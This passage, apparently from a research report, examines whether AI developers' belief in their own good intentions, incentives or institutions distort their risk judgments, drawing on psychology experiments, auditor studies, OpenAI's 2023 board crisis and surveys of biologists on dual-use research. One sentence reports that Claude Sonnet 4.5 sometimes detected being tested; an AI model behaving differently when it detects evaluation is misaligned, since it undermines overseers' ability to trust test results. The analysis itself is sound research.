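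Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reran a random sample of published studies with two and a half times as many participants. In the original studies, 73 per cent of the findings showed licensing. In the new ones, 8 per cent did, 72 per cent showed no effect, and 20 per cent showed the opposite, with people who had done something good behaving better afterwards. That last result is closer to the favourable view of developers than to the view in this section.

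The effect may still be real under some conditions. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, found an effect of 0.51 in studies where other people could see what participants did and −0.01 in studies where nobody could, after correcting for publication bias. This difference could explain why Donnelly's team, who ran all their replications online, found so little.

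If this is right, people behave worse after a good deed because they expect others to forgive them, not because the deed has convinced them that they are good. A company with a reputation for safety might then be less careful in public because it expects the benefit of the doubt. But this could happen even if the company didn't think it deserved that reputation. Moral licensing is therefore weak evidence that developers' private belief in their own goodness distorts their judgment.

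### Toxicologists judging chemicals

Expertise might protect people from the errors that students made in rating nuclear power. The best evidence on this comes from toxicologists, whose profession is to judge how dangerous chemicals are. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed American toxicologists and found that those in industry considered chemicals safer than those in universities did. A later survey in Canada found a similar division.

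These toxicologists had similar training and could read the same journals, so the difference shows that expertise does not produce agreement about risk. It does not show that belief in their employer's good purposes caused the difference. People who already think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for chemical companies, and industry toxicologists may know more about how factories control exposure. Their salaries might also influence them, a possibility researchers have tested separately by paying people to take a side or assigning them one. The surveys also do not show which group was right.

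A British survey is better evidence because it tested for the affect heuristic directly. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, asked members of the British Toxicology Society for a quick rating of 30 chemicals from bad to good. They then asked how risky it would be to be exposed to each chemical at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Nearly every answer should have been "hardly at all", but 95 of 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they felt worse about, with a median correlation of −0.50. Feelings were therefore linked to risk estimates even among experts judging their own subject. Some of them may have felt bad about a chemical because they knew it was toxic, but that should have made little difference at such a low dose.

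### Applying the view to AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, including its developers. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain why they think people would build it anyway. They accept that money, status and the replacement argument have some influence, but don't think these explain most of what AI companies do. They think a larger part of the explanation is that clever, enthusiastic people often misjudge their own projects.

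Their examples are inventors and scientists who harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. Isaac Newton made himself ill with mercury during his alchemy experiments. Selfishness cannot easily explain these cases, since a purely selfish inventor would still have wanted to stay alive.

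But the examples do not all show the same error. Valier may have known that rockets were dangerous and accepted the risk, and Newton could not have known much about mercury poisoning. Midgley fits best, although he also had a professional interest in defending his product. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose people who came to harm. Many more inventors were careful and died of old age, but their cases are less memorable. The examples therefore show that people sometimes misjudge risks to themselves, but not how often.

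One difficulty for their argument about particular companies is that the leaders of those companies have talked openly about catastrophe. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei, of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. By comparison, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit.

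People blinded to danger by their good intentions would probably not give such figures. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI researchers have become used to extreme risks, and that some may repeat the numbers without feeling what they mean. They also think even these estimates are too low. They may be right, but they present much of this as a guess, and it is hard to test, because no estimate could count against them if low ones are taken as denial and high ones as numbness. The public statements suggest a narrower version of their argument, in which developers have identified the hazard and the distortion comes later, when they decide they can manage it or should go ahead anyway.

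Yudkowsky and Soares are also suspicious of a reason AI researchers now often give for continuing, which is that if they stop, China will build the technology first and the result will be worse. They say OpenAI's founders did not give this reason at the start, so it may be a justification that people found after they had decided to build it. It might equally be an honest response to events, since Chinese companies are much stronger competitors now than they were in 2015.

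A more persuasive part of their account is about who founds these companies. Both authors spoke to many of the future leaders beforehand, and they report that people who seriously worried that the problem might be very hard did not found OpenAI. Those who went ahead were people who could convince themselves that it would be all right. If so, the industry may have selected optimists rather than distorted anyone's judgment, and those optimists would sincerely report that their views had not changed since they joined.

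### From volunteers to companies

None of the experiments on the five tendencies measured AI developers. Surveys of AI researchers have covered risks and benefits, but not in a way that tests whether one judgment distorts the other. The effects could be larger or smaller in a company than in a laboratory. The Oregon students had no stake in natural gas, while developers may have worked for years on a technology, so developers' feelings are probably stronger. But the students made quick ratings that nobody would check, while developers can take weeks over an assessment, run tests and argue with colleagues, so the effects could also be smaller.

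Finucane's team asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 hazards, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Careful analysis may therefore weaken the affect heuristic, but students without a time limit still showed it.

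Colleagues with different hopes might cancel out one another's errors. But people recruited for their commitment to a company's mission are likely to share the same hopes, and averaging their opinions would leave the shared error in place.

### Critics think well of themselves too

The same tendencies should affect safety advocates and critics of AI companies, who also believe that they mean well and see more clearly than others. In the Oregon experiment, texts about high risks led students to see fewer benefits, so people who fear AI may underestimate how many lives it could save. The British toxicologists saw too much danger in tiny doses of chemicals they disliked. A critic with a bias blind spot will also easily detect a company's self-interest but struggle to notice their own attraction to being the person who warned everyone.

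This objection can also be made against Yudkowsky and Soares. They say they gave their warnings openly in 2015 and met with little sympathy, while others founded companies. Their account may be accurate, but it is also the kind of flattering comparison that almost everyone makes.

The objection defeats a common argument that a developer's risk estimate must be too low because the developer has a high opinion of itself. If nearly everyone has such an opinion, the developer's having one cannot show which side is mistaken about the risk. It also cannot explain why one company is more careful than another, unless the companies differ in how strongly their staff hold these beliefs or in how their procedures correct for them.

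Even if the objection is right, developers differ from critics because they decide whether to train and release a model. If nobody checks their claims, overconfident developers may harm other people without their consent, whereas overly alarmed critics may delay some benefits to the public or prevent them. Both groups need checking, but the need is more urgent wherever a biased judgment becomes a decision without anyone else's consent.

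### What this view predicts

If developers' belief in their own good intentions distorts how they identify hazards, they should see more potential for misuse in a rival's project than in an identical project of their own. Researchers could test this by giving developers the same project description under different company names. Developers would also be likely to lower their risk estimates after reading about benefits unrelated to safety. Academic scientists with little money at stake should make similar errors, which would be harder to explain by commercial incentives alone.

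On this view, developers under outside review are likely to accept criticism of details more readily than criticism of their overall judgment, which they are likely to attribute to the reviewers' bias or ignorance. They are likely to be most resistant where they get little feedback, as with rare catastrophes, and more open about failings that have already come to light, such as missed deadlines or bugs that users have reported.

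If this view is correct, AI developers who believe in their own good intentions are likely to write rules for themselves that leave more room for discretion than the rules they propose for others, because they trust their own judgment more. They are also likely to be too confident that they will keep their own rules when doing so requires sacrifice, and outsiders are likely to predict the developers' conduct more accurately than the developers do.

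The view would lose much of its support if the developers who most strongly believe in their own good intentions identified as many hazards as equally informed outsiders, gave similar risk estimates for their own and rivals' models, and changed those estimates as readily after bad news from a reviewer as after good news.

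## The view that incentives and institutions matter more than beliefs

According to the third explanation, developers' judgments of risk depend mainly on who pays them, how close their rivals are, what earns a promotion and who has the power to stop a release. If so, a company that replaced its idealistic staff with equally skilled but less idealistic people would reach much the same risk assessments.

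People who hold this view also have to explain why developers speak so well of their own intentions. Some of this talk may be publicity, since a reputation for good intentions helps a company hire staff, raise money and reassure lawmakers. Some of it may be sincere, but from people who came to believe that building the technology was right only after they took a job building it. Either way, developers' belief in their own good intentions could be common in companies that take large risks without causing those companies to take them.

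### Pressure that professionals do not notice

American law requires public companies to have outside accountants audit their financial reports, but the companies pay these auditors, and their managers have usually chosen them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most auditors in this position are not knowingly dishonest. Pressure to please the client builds gradually and slants their conclusions without their noticing, a process the researchers call "moral seduction". The auditors attribute complaints about conflicts of interest to ignorant or hostile outsiders.

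Its examples include stock analysts at investment banks, which wanted business from the companies the analysts covered. In 2000 the Nasdaq index fell by 41 per cent, yet 99 per cent of brokerage analysts' recommendations were "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". Moral seduction would explain that figure, but so would analysts flattering companies with ratings they knew were too high.

Organisations also influence the rules they have to follow, and this doesn't require anyone to have an unusually high opinion of their own character. In June 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, proposed to stop auditors selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The big accounting firms lobbied hard and gave much more money to the main political parties, and members of Congress pressured the commission. The final rule let the firms keep consulting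 as long as their clients disclosed the fees. It did not prevent the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

### Learning one's side before the evidence

Lawyers' predictions about their own cases tend to favour their side. But as Spamann (2024) notes, lawyers also choose which side to work for, so the same difficulty arises as with the industry toxicologists. Experimenters can avoid it by assigning people to sides at random.

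*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports a bargaining experiment, which Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They guessed what the real judge had awarded, with a one-dollar bonus for coming within $5,000, and named a settlement that a neutral person would think fair. Then they bargained over real money, and paid legal costs for every five minutes without a deal. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the case, while the others learned it only after giving their answers, just before the bargaining.

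Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often than pairs who learned them later. Both groups had the same financial interests by the time they bargained, so money alone could not explain the difference. Autor points out that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers allowed for how differently the two people in a pair saw the case. Learning their side early had changed what participants believed, and those beliefs made a settlement less likely.

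The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, leaned towards no effect, though they count the replication as a success. In their data, participants who knew their side gave more weight to legal arguments that favoured it, and this accounted for the whole drop in settlements.

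*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a follow-up study, used the same lawsuit to test a remedy for the bias. The subjects were 98 business students, whose results counted towards a course grade. Some had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Among students who did not, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, and 9 of 26 pairs failed to settle. Among those who did, the gap was $4,676, and only 1 of 23 pairs failed to settle. Both groups had just as much to gain from winning, so thinking about their weaknesses had removed most of a bias that the students' roles had created. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues had only told people about the bias, which did not help. Like the Stanford students, those people expected the bias in others but not in themselves.

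### When an interest becomes a sincere belief

Students may be easier to sway than professionals. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from the big accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 per cent. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4 times in 100. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

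Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the pressure on the auditors was very weak. The clients were imaginary, and the auditors did not have to justify their answers to anyone. The auditors also had reason to be strict, because the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after its conviction for obstructing justice.

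The next experiment tested whether people believe their own slanted judgments. Participants valued a fictional company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Each adviser wrote a public report and a private one that only the experimenter would see, and earned $3 if the private valuation came within $3 million of a figure set by a panel of professors. Advisers who had exaggerated on purpose should have dropped the exaggeration in private to earn the bonus. The advisers' private valuations still favoured their own side, so Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed what they had reported.

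Roles can also affect how professionals assess danger. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, describes research in which psychologists judged how risky criminal defendants were. Given the same facts, those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment in which participants' own verdicts favoured their side even though they believed the judge had already decided the case and arguing for that side could no longer help it.

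These results make it hard to treat incentives and sincere beliefs as rival explanations. A person acquires an interest in an outcome, pays more attention to the evidence that favors it, forms an honest but slanted opinion and acts on it. Developers' sincere views may therefore still result from their employer's interests. If their opinions become slanted while they are reading the evidence, removing the interest later may not correct them. AI developers nearly always know which conclusion would serve their interests before they see a model's test results.

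The experiments also count against the view that money is what matters. The auditors' pay did not depend on their answers, yet a sentence about who had hired them shifted their approvals. A charity or university laboratory could produce the same kind of loyalty. None of these studies measured people's belief in their own good intentions, and a plaintiff can overrate a lawsuit without any opinion about whether plaintiffs are good people.

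### Policies that treat scientists as individuals

In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans applies the institutional view to biology. Weiss Evans argues that American policy relies on a myth of "lone hero scientists" who work apart from society. Policymakers try to separate good researchers from bad actors, and assume that good intentions lead to good outcomes. As a result, they focus mostly on known pathogens and known suspects and give little attention to the rest of biology, where unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear.

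The article's main example is an American drug company whose researchers had spent years training AI models to predict whether molecules were toxic. After being invited to speak at a security conference, they set a model to look for more toxicity instead of less. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, although they had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola.

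Weiss Evans blames the system around these researchers, which did not train them to consider misuse or reward them for doing so. But an outside invitation was enough to make them see the problem, without any change to their pay or careers, and they then published what they had found. The case is good evidence that scientists need someone to ask them about misuse, but weaker evidence that commercial pressure had kept these researchers from seeing the risk.

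Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, make a related argument about synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer. Governments had planned to educate biologists because their awareness of misuse was low. Marris and colleagues think education is worthwhile, but object that these programmes portray scientists as "naive dupes" and leave out the institutions that fund and direct the work.

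A course in ethics suits the institutions because it leaves their budgets and programmes alone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent $35 million on one synthetic biology programme between 2012 and 2014 and planned to spend another $115 million. Yet Marris and colleagues found that people discussing misuse kept returning to terrorists and amateurs. Investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a biologist at a government defence laboratory. His orders would have passed the checks that DNA suppliers later introduced. In this account, the institutions' own ignorance does the most harm. They overlook facts that would make their goals harder to pursue, often without realising it.

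Laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by practice and cannot get from a published paper. At a workshop that Marris and colleagues organised, a synthetic biologist predicted that engineering methods would make many of the usual difficulties "go away". Security experts then worried that terrorists would benefit. Other synthetic biologists replied that the work would still need large teams and solid infrastructure. The field's supporters apparently did not notice that they were describing the work as easy when they promoted it and hard when they defended it.

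The founders of synthetic biology talked freely about its dangers. Marris and colleagues suggest that this made the technology sound powerful, attracted funding and showed the founders to be thoughtful. AI executives who warn of catastrophe could benefit in the same ways. Both groups may be sincere, but their candour about danger is poor evidence that they are free from institutional interests.

Marris and colleagues relied on their own observations of meetings and did not measure how common these habits were. They are also social scientists, whose profession would gain influence if policymakers took their advice, so their theory applies to them too.

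### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's founders tried to protect its mission from financial pressure through its legal structure. They set it up as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019, when OpenAI needed far more money for computing, it created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, owed its duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive.

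On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it but giving few details. The four directors who made the decision were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their board seats.

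Many employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But their letter accused the directors of undermining the mission, and the board had told them little about its reasons. Money, loyalty and belief in the mission each gave the staff a reason to want Altman back, so the episode does not show which of these motivated them. The board's legal power had little effect once the staff and the company's main partner opposed it.

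A law firm hired to review Altman's dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In The Economist that May, Toner and McCauley wrote that they had hoped a company with OpenAI's structure could govern itself, but now believed that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments had to regulate. They had lost the dispute and had reason to blame the structure instead of their own handling of it. Still, their conclusion does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having had bad intentions.

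In December 2024 OpenAI proposed changing its structure again. It would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and end the non-profit's control over it. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint its directors, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The conversion also removed the caps on investors' returns.

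The need for capital explains much of this history, as the incentive view would predict. OpenAI had said in its early filings that it did not need to generate a financial return. Public officials with legal powers also limited what the company could do, which supports the view's other claim, that institutions matter.

### Biologists in industry and universities

In the National Academies' 2007 survey of American life scientists, those in companies saw more potential for misuse in their work than those in universities did. This is evidence against the idea that profit blinds people to danger.

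| Employer | Called their current work dual-use | Work in a listed class of concern | Had changed their research over misuse concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26% of 147 | 6% of 147 | 19% of 204 |
| Universities | 13% of 919 | 6% of 919 | 12% of 1,002 |
| Government | 31% of 81 | 11% of 81 | 21% of 121 |

The industry sample is small (147 people, compared with 919 in the other group), but the main result is unlikely to be due to chance. The true gap between the groups in calling one's work dual-use is probably between about 6 and 21 percentage points. The gap in changing one's research is less certain, at between about 1 and 13 points. A more serious problem is that only about one in six invited scientists took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

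Industry and university scientists were equally likely to place their work in one of the seven listed classes of experiment, which resemble those in the Fink report. But industry scientists were more likely to count other work as dual-use. They may have been more alert to the issue, perhaps because their employers deal with regulators, export controls and lawyers. Or they may have done more work that really was dual-use but not on the list. The National Academies note that some agricultural and pharmaceutical research fits this description, such as work on how to formulate or spread a substance.

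The figures on changed research are similarly ambiguous, because the most common change was to talk less about one's work, which many companies want from their scientists anyway.

These figures are evidence against the simple claim that the profit motive blinds companies to risk. They are compatible with a broader version of the incentive view, because companies also have financial reasons to avoid scandals and lawsuits. But incentives could then explain either result, so the view is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which incentive will dominate. One reasonable guess is that companies notice dangers that could cost them money and neglect those that would harm only other people.

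### From university biologists to AI companies

Most of the evidence on biologists comes from universities, which employed 77 per cent of respondents in the sector comparison above. A professor who gives up a risky experiment may lose a grant or a publication. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival, and its employees may own shares in it. If incentives distort judgment, the distortion is probably worse in AI than among university biologists.

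AI development also has far fewer decision-makers than biology. The United States had about 146,000 employed life scientists with doctorates in 2003, any of whom might have started a dangerous project, whereas only a few companies build the leading AI models. An average across thousands of biologists is therefore a poor guide to what a handful of executives will do, and one company's board or legal structure can matter a great deal. A small number of companies should be easier for a government to supervise, too.

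Biologists have worked under outside rules for longer than AI developers have. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous microbes and toxins must register with the government, and about 12,000 people were working with these microbes and toxins in 2008. The government added a policy on dual-use research in 2012. Rules for AI are less settled. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) describes a 2023 American order that required developers to report very large models trained mainly on biological sequences. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025, and state and European laws have since filled part of the gap. Where biologists have been cautious, the law may be part of the reason, so AI companies with the same attitudes might be less cautious.

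Pannu and colleagues also give an example of good intentions without much institutional support. More than 100 people, many of them academics who build biological AI models, had promised to evaluate their systems for safety and security problems before release. But no third party had published a biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for AI developers than for biologists. Dando and Rappert met many biologists who had barely thought about misuse, whereas the heads of leading AI companies have publicly estimated the chance of catastrophe. Findings about biologists' awareness therefore apply poorly to those executives. The leaders of synthetic biology, who promoted their field while warning about it, are a closer comparison.

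Finally, an AI system may itself act harmfully. A virus can escape by accident, but it cannot detect that researchers are testing it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes could. Biologists who think about misuse ask what other people might do with their results. AI developers must also ask what harm the model might cause when nobody intends any, and surveys about bioterrorism contain no evidence on how well people answer that question.

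Some of the biologists' experience applies to AI. Pannu and colleagues recommend that AI evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a virus spread, instead of working from lists of known pathogens. That advice does not depend on whether biologists and AI developers have similar motives.

### How to separate belief from incentive

Researchers could adapt the lawsuit and auditor experiments to AI. They could give trained evaluators early test results for a model whose later faults are known to the researchers but not to the evaluators. Half of the evaluators, chosen at random, would earn a bonus for recommending release, and the rest would get a fixed fee. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would first read a sincere account of the developer's good intentions, and the rest would read a neutral description of the company. All the evaluators would then make a public recommendation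 and privately estimate the number of serious faults, with a reward for accurate estimates.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The bonus changes public recommendations but not private estimates | Evaluators knowingly shade their reports |
| The bonus changes both | The incentive has produced a sincere belief |
| The account of good intentions lowers private estimates even on a fixed fee | Belief in good intentions distorts judgment without a financial incentive |
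| The account lowers estimates only when there is a bonus | People use good intentions to justify what already pays |

Such an experiment would need about 230 people, 115 in each half, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on the auditors. Testing whether the bonus and the account strengthen each other would take roughly four times as many. Frontier companies may not have enough risk evaluators for that, so researchers might have to recruit elsewhere or persuade several companies to cooperate.

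A second design would correct the main weakness of the biologists' survey, which compared people doing different work. Researchers could show the same project descriptions to scientists in companies and universities and ask each group to list the possible misuses. Any difference between the groups' lists could not come from the projects, although it might still come from the kind of person who joins a company.

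Studies of real careers would help with that last problem. Researchers could record AI employees' private risk estimates before and after they sell their shares, move to a university or join a regulator. If the estimates rise soon after the financial interest ends, the interest was probably lowering them. If they stay the same, the interest may never have affected them, or it may have shaped a belief that outlasted it. To tell which, researchers would need to question people before they accept the job.

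## Whether well-meaning researchers find the hazards in their own work

Biologists have answered questions about the dangers of their own research for about twenty years, so there is some evidence on whether well-meaning people notice those dangers. The evidence on AI developers is thinner, mainly one interview study, the companies' published safety frameworks and several incidents in 2026 that tested how well the companies had prepared.

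### The 2007 survey of American biologists

The largest of the studies is a 2007 survey by the National Academies and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). They sent a web questionnaire to 10,000 life scientists who were AAAS members, and 1,570 completed it, most of them mid-career academics. They defined "dual-use" in case respondents didn't know the term, then asked whether any research the respondents were conducting or managing had dual-use potential.

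In one survey, 16 per cent of respondents (215 of 1,376) considered their research dual-use. The questionnaire also described seven classes of experiment that a federal advisory board thought might need special review, and 82 respondents placed their work in at least one of them. About 25 of those 82 (30 per cent) did not consider their research dual-use.

The survey can't show how many of these 25 people overlooked a hazard, because nobody independently assessed their projects. They recognised their own work in an official list of worrying experiments, but the advisory board meant the list to pick out projects for a first look and did not assume that every project on it was dual-use. Some of the 25 may have known their experiments well enough to rule out misuse.

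More respondents differed from the list in the other direction. About 158 of the 215 who called their research dual-use did not place it in any of the seven classes, so they saw a potential for misuse that they would not have found by using the list.

In a survey of American life scientists, 15 per cent of respondents (260 of 1,744) had changed how they did or shared their research because they worried that someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. At a forum in Budapest in March 2008, 59 people interested in biosecurity guessed by a show of hands how many American life scientists had taken such steps. Forty-three guessed fewer than ten, and only one guessed more than 250. The attendees underestimated researchers' caution, although the poll was informal and the survey's low response rate may have exaggerated the difference.

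Most of the changes were modest. Nine per cent of respondents had limited their conversations about their research, 4 per cent had dropped a project or experiment, and 1 per cent had decided not to submit a paper. Four per cent had decided against working with particular colleagues or students. A few respondents made hostile comments about foreign scientists, which disturbed the National Academies committee. Avoiding a collaborator may sometimes be sensible, but it can also let researchers attribute the danger to other people and leave their own experiments unexamined.

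Among respondents who considered their current work dual-use, 38 per cent had made a change, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. This suggests that scientists who see a hazard are more likely to act on it. But the second group was much larger, and included about 127 of the people who had made changes, compared with about 81 in the first. Some of the 127 may have given up risky work, so that their work by 2007 no longer seemed dual-use. And most of the respondents who considered their work dual-use had changed nothing, perhaps because they thought the risk was small.

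Respondents who called their own research dual-use gave almost the same average estimate of bioterrorism risk as everyone else. On average, respondents put the chance that dual-use research would help someone commit an act of bioterrorism within five years at 28 per cent, though half said 10 per cent or less.

### Knowing the debate without applying it

By 2012 the subject was much harder for biologists to miss. Two teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals, and the general press covered the argument over whether to publish their papers in full. Engel-Glatter and Ienca, in *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, describe interviews that winter with 19 microbiologists, virologists and cell biologists in Switzerland, from doctoral students to full professors.

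All 19 interviewees knew about the debate, and most saw at once why it mattered. Yet almost none had considered how their own work might be misused. When asked, they said that their pathogens were not very dangerous, did not infect people, or were being observed rather than engineered. These are reasonable points, and none of their projects met the American definition of dual-use research of concern, but most said they had not thought about the question before.

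Anyone applying the same reasons would have judged the mousepox experiment safe, since it used a virus harmless to people and was not meant to make that virus deadlier. The interviewer had described this experiment to the Swiss scientists. One of them did recognise during the conversation that their own work could be misused.

Interviewees disagreed about whether scientists are responsible for what others do with their results. Many thought they are not, and one compared holding them responsible to blaming the inventors of cars for road deaths. Some who rejected responsibility for themselves also complained that other scientists lacked social responsibility or acted from selfish motives. This resembles a comparison belief, and hardly anyone in the group had examined their own research.

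Nineteen people chosen for their variety can't show how common these attitudes are, but the Swiss Academy of Sciences heard similar views in a series of discussions with 46 scientists. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) summarises those discussions. Most participants thought that their responsibility to society went beyond obeying the law, but only a small minority routinely considered misuse. Awareness was greatest among people who worked with dangerous pathogens and among some synthetic biologists, who described considering misuse as part of designing an experiment. Researchers may therefore look for hazards where the danger is already obvious and miss the less obvious ones.

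### Accepting responsibility without looking

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, compared scientists' behaviour with their own standards. In early 2022 they contacted 347 people at a leading American university and received 183 responses. They kept 127 after removing people who had rushed or failed an attention check. All the participants worked in laboratories that directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses.

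To keep the survey short, the researchers asked most participants about only one of three risks, chosen at random: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of the laboratory's biological materials, or the release of information that could help someone cause harm. Participants reported how often they considered that risk in their own laboratory and how often a typical scientist in their field should consider it.

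| | Accidents | Deliberate misuse | Information release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider the risk | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Had attended training focused on the risk | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Faculty who considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Other researchers who did so | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |

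Nearly all participants thought that a typical scientist should consider each risk at least once a year, but the most common answer among students, postdocs and staff was that they never or almost never considered misuse or the release of information. Four in five of those asked about misuse accepted responsibility for it, so feeling responsible is poor evidence that someone has looked for a hazard.

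The samples are very small. With 1 success in 24, the true share among similar researchers could be anywhere from almost zero to about 21 per cent, and the differences between the three risks could be partly due to chance. Greene and colleagues also concede that a calendar is a crude measure. A scientist might reasonably think about misuse when hiring someone or planning a new project rather than at fixed intervals.

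Most participants were still comfortable with their own laboratories. When the researchers asked how much harm each laboratory could cause if its members were careless, 71 of 91 answers were "no harm at all" or "a small amount". Most also rated their laboratory's handling of the risks as neutral or good, although most laboratories almost never discussed misuse at their meetings.

Researchers who think about harm may still miss some kinds of it. Among 17 participants who answered a separate set of questions, most had considered harm to the public, but far fewer had considered harm to crops, farm animals or physical materials.

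### Why they did not look

The most innocent explanation is that the work was safe. Nearly all of the American participants worked in laboratories at the lower levels of biological containment, and Engel-Glatter and Ienca's interviewees studied relatively mild pathogens. If a project has no potential for misuse, little is lost when nobody looks for it. But containment levels reflect how dangerous an organism is to handle, and some worrying research needs no dangerous organism. Greene and colleagues give the examples of computer models of viruses and studies of how the immune system is regulated. Asking experts might not settle which researchers were right about their own projects, because in a study that Greene and colleagues cite, experts disagreed widely about how much synthetic biology research has dual-use potential.

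Lack of training is a second possible explanation. None of the Swiss interviewees had received any training on dual-use research, while all of them had thought about accidents, which Swiss law regulates tightly. At the American university, most people had attended training on accidents, but few had attended any on misuse. Training cannot be the whole explanation, though, because students, postdocs and staff met their own standard about as often for information release as for accidents, even though hardly anyone had training on information release.

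Participants also thought that their careers discouraged them from looking for risks. Only seven of those who answered thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of them. Participants expected that dealing with the risks of releasing information would be a mild burden while designing a project (2.4 on a five-point scale) but a heavier one while writing it up (3.3). A young scientist who first notices a problem at that later stage may have to give up a paper that their next job depends on.

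None of these studies measured whether scientists believed in their own good intentions, but such a belief would fit the results. A scientist who means well can still drop a flask, so trusting one's own motives is no reason to worry less about accidents. Misuse requires someone with bad motives, and a scientist who trusts everyone in the laboratory may find such a person hard to imagine. But compulsory safety training would also lead people to think more about accidents than misuse. A better test would compare equally trained scientists who differ in how strongly they trust their own motives and those of their colleagues.

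Asking researchers about hazards sometimes helps them notice one in their own work. One Swiss scientist noticed a hazard during an interview, and an invitation to a security conference led the drug researchers in Weiss Evans's example to see what their toxicity model could do. Greene and colleagues recommend making such questions part of ordinary work. They point to the Dual-Use Quickscan, a checklist from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, which would let most projects pass quickly and identify the few that need more thought.

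### Developers of AI agents

The closest study of AI developers comes from IBM, which is not among the leading developers of general-purpose models. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people from different product teams who build AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Before the interview, each developer was given a list of principles that included reliability, privacy and fairness, and chose the three that most concerned them for their product. In the interview, they ranked five risks and traced the causes and consequences of one that their team had tried to reduce.

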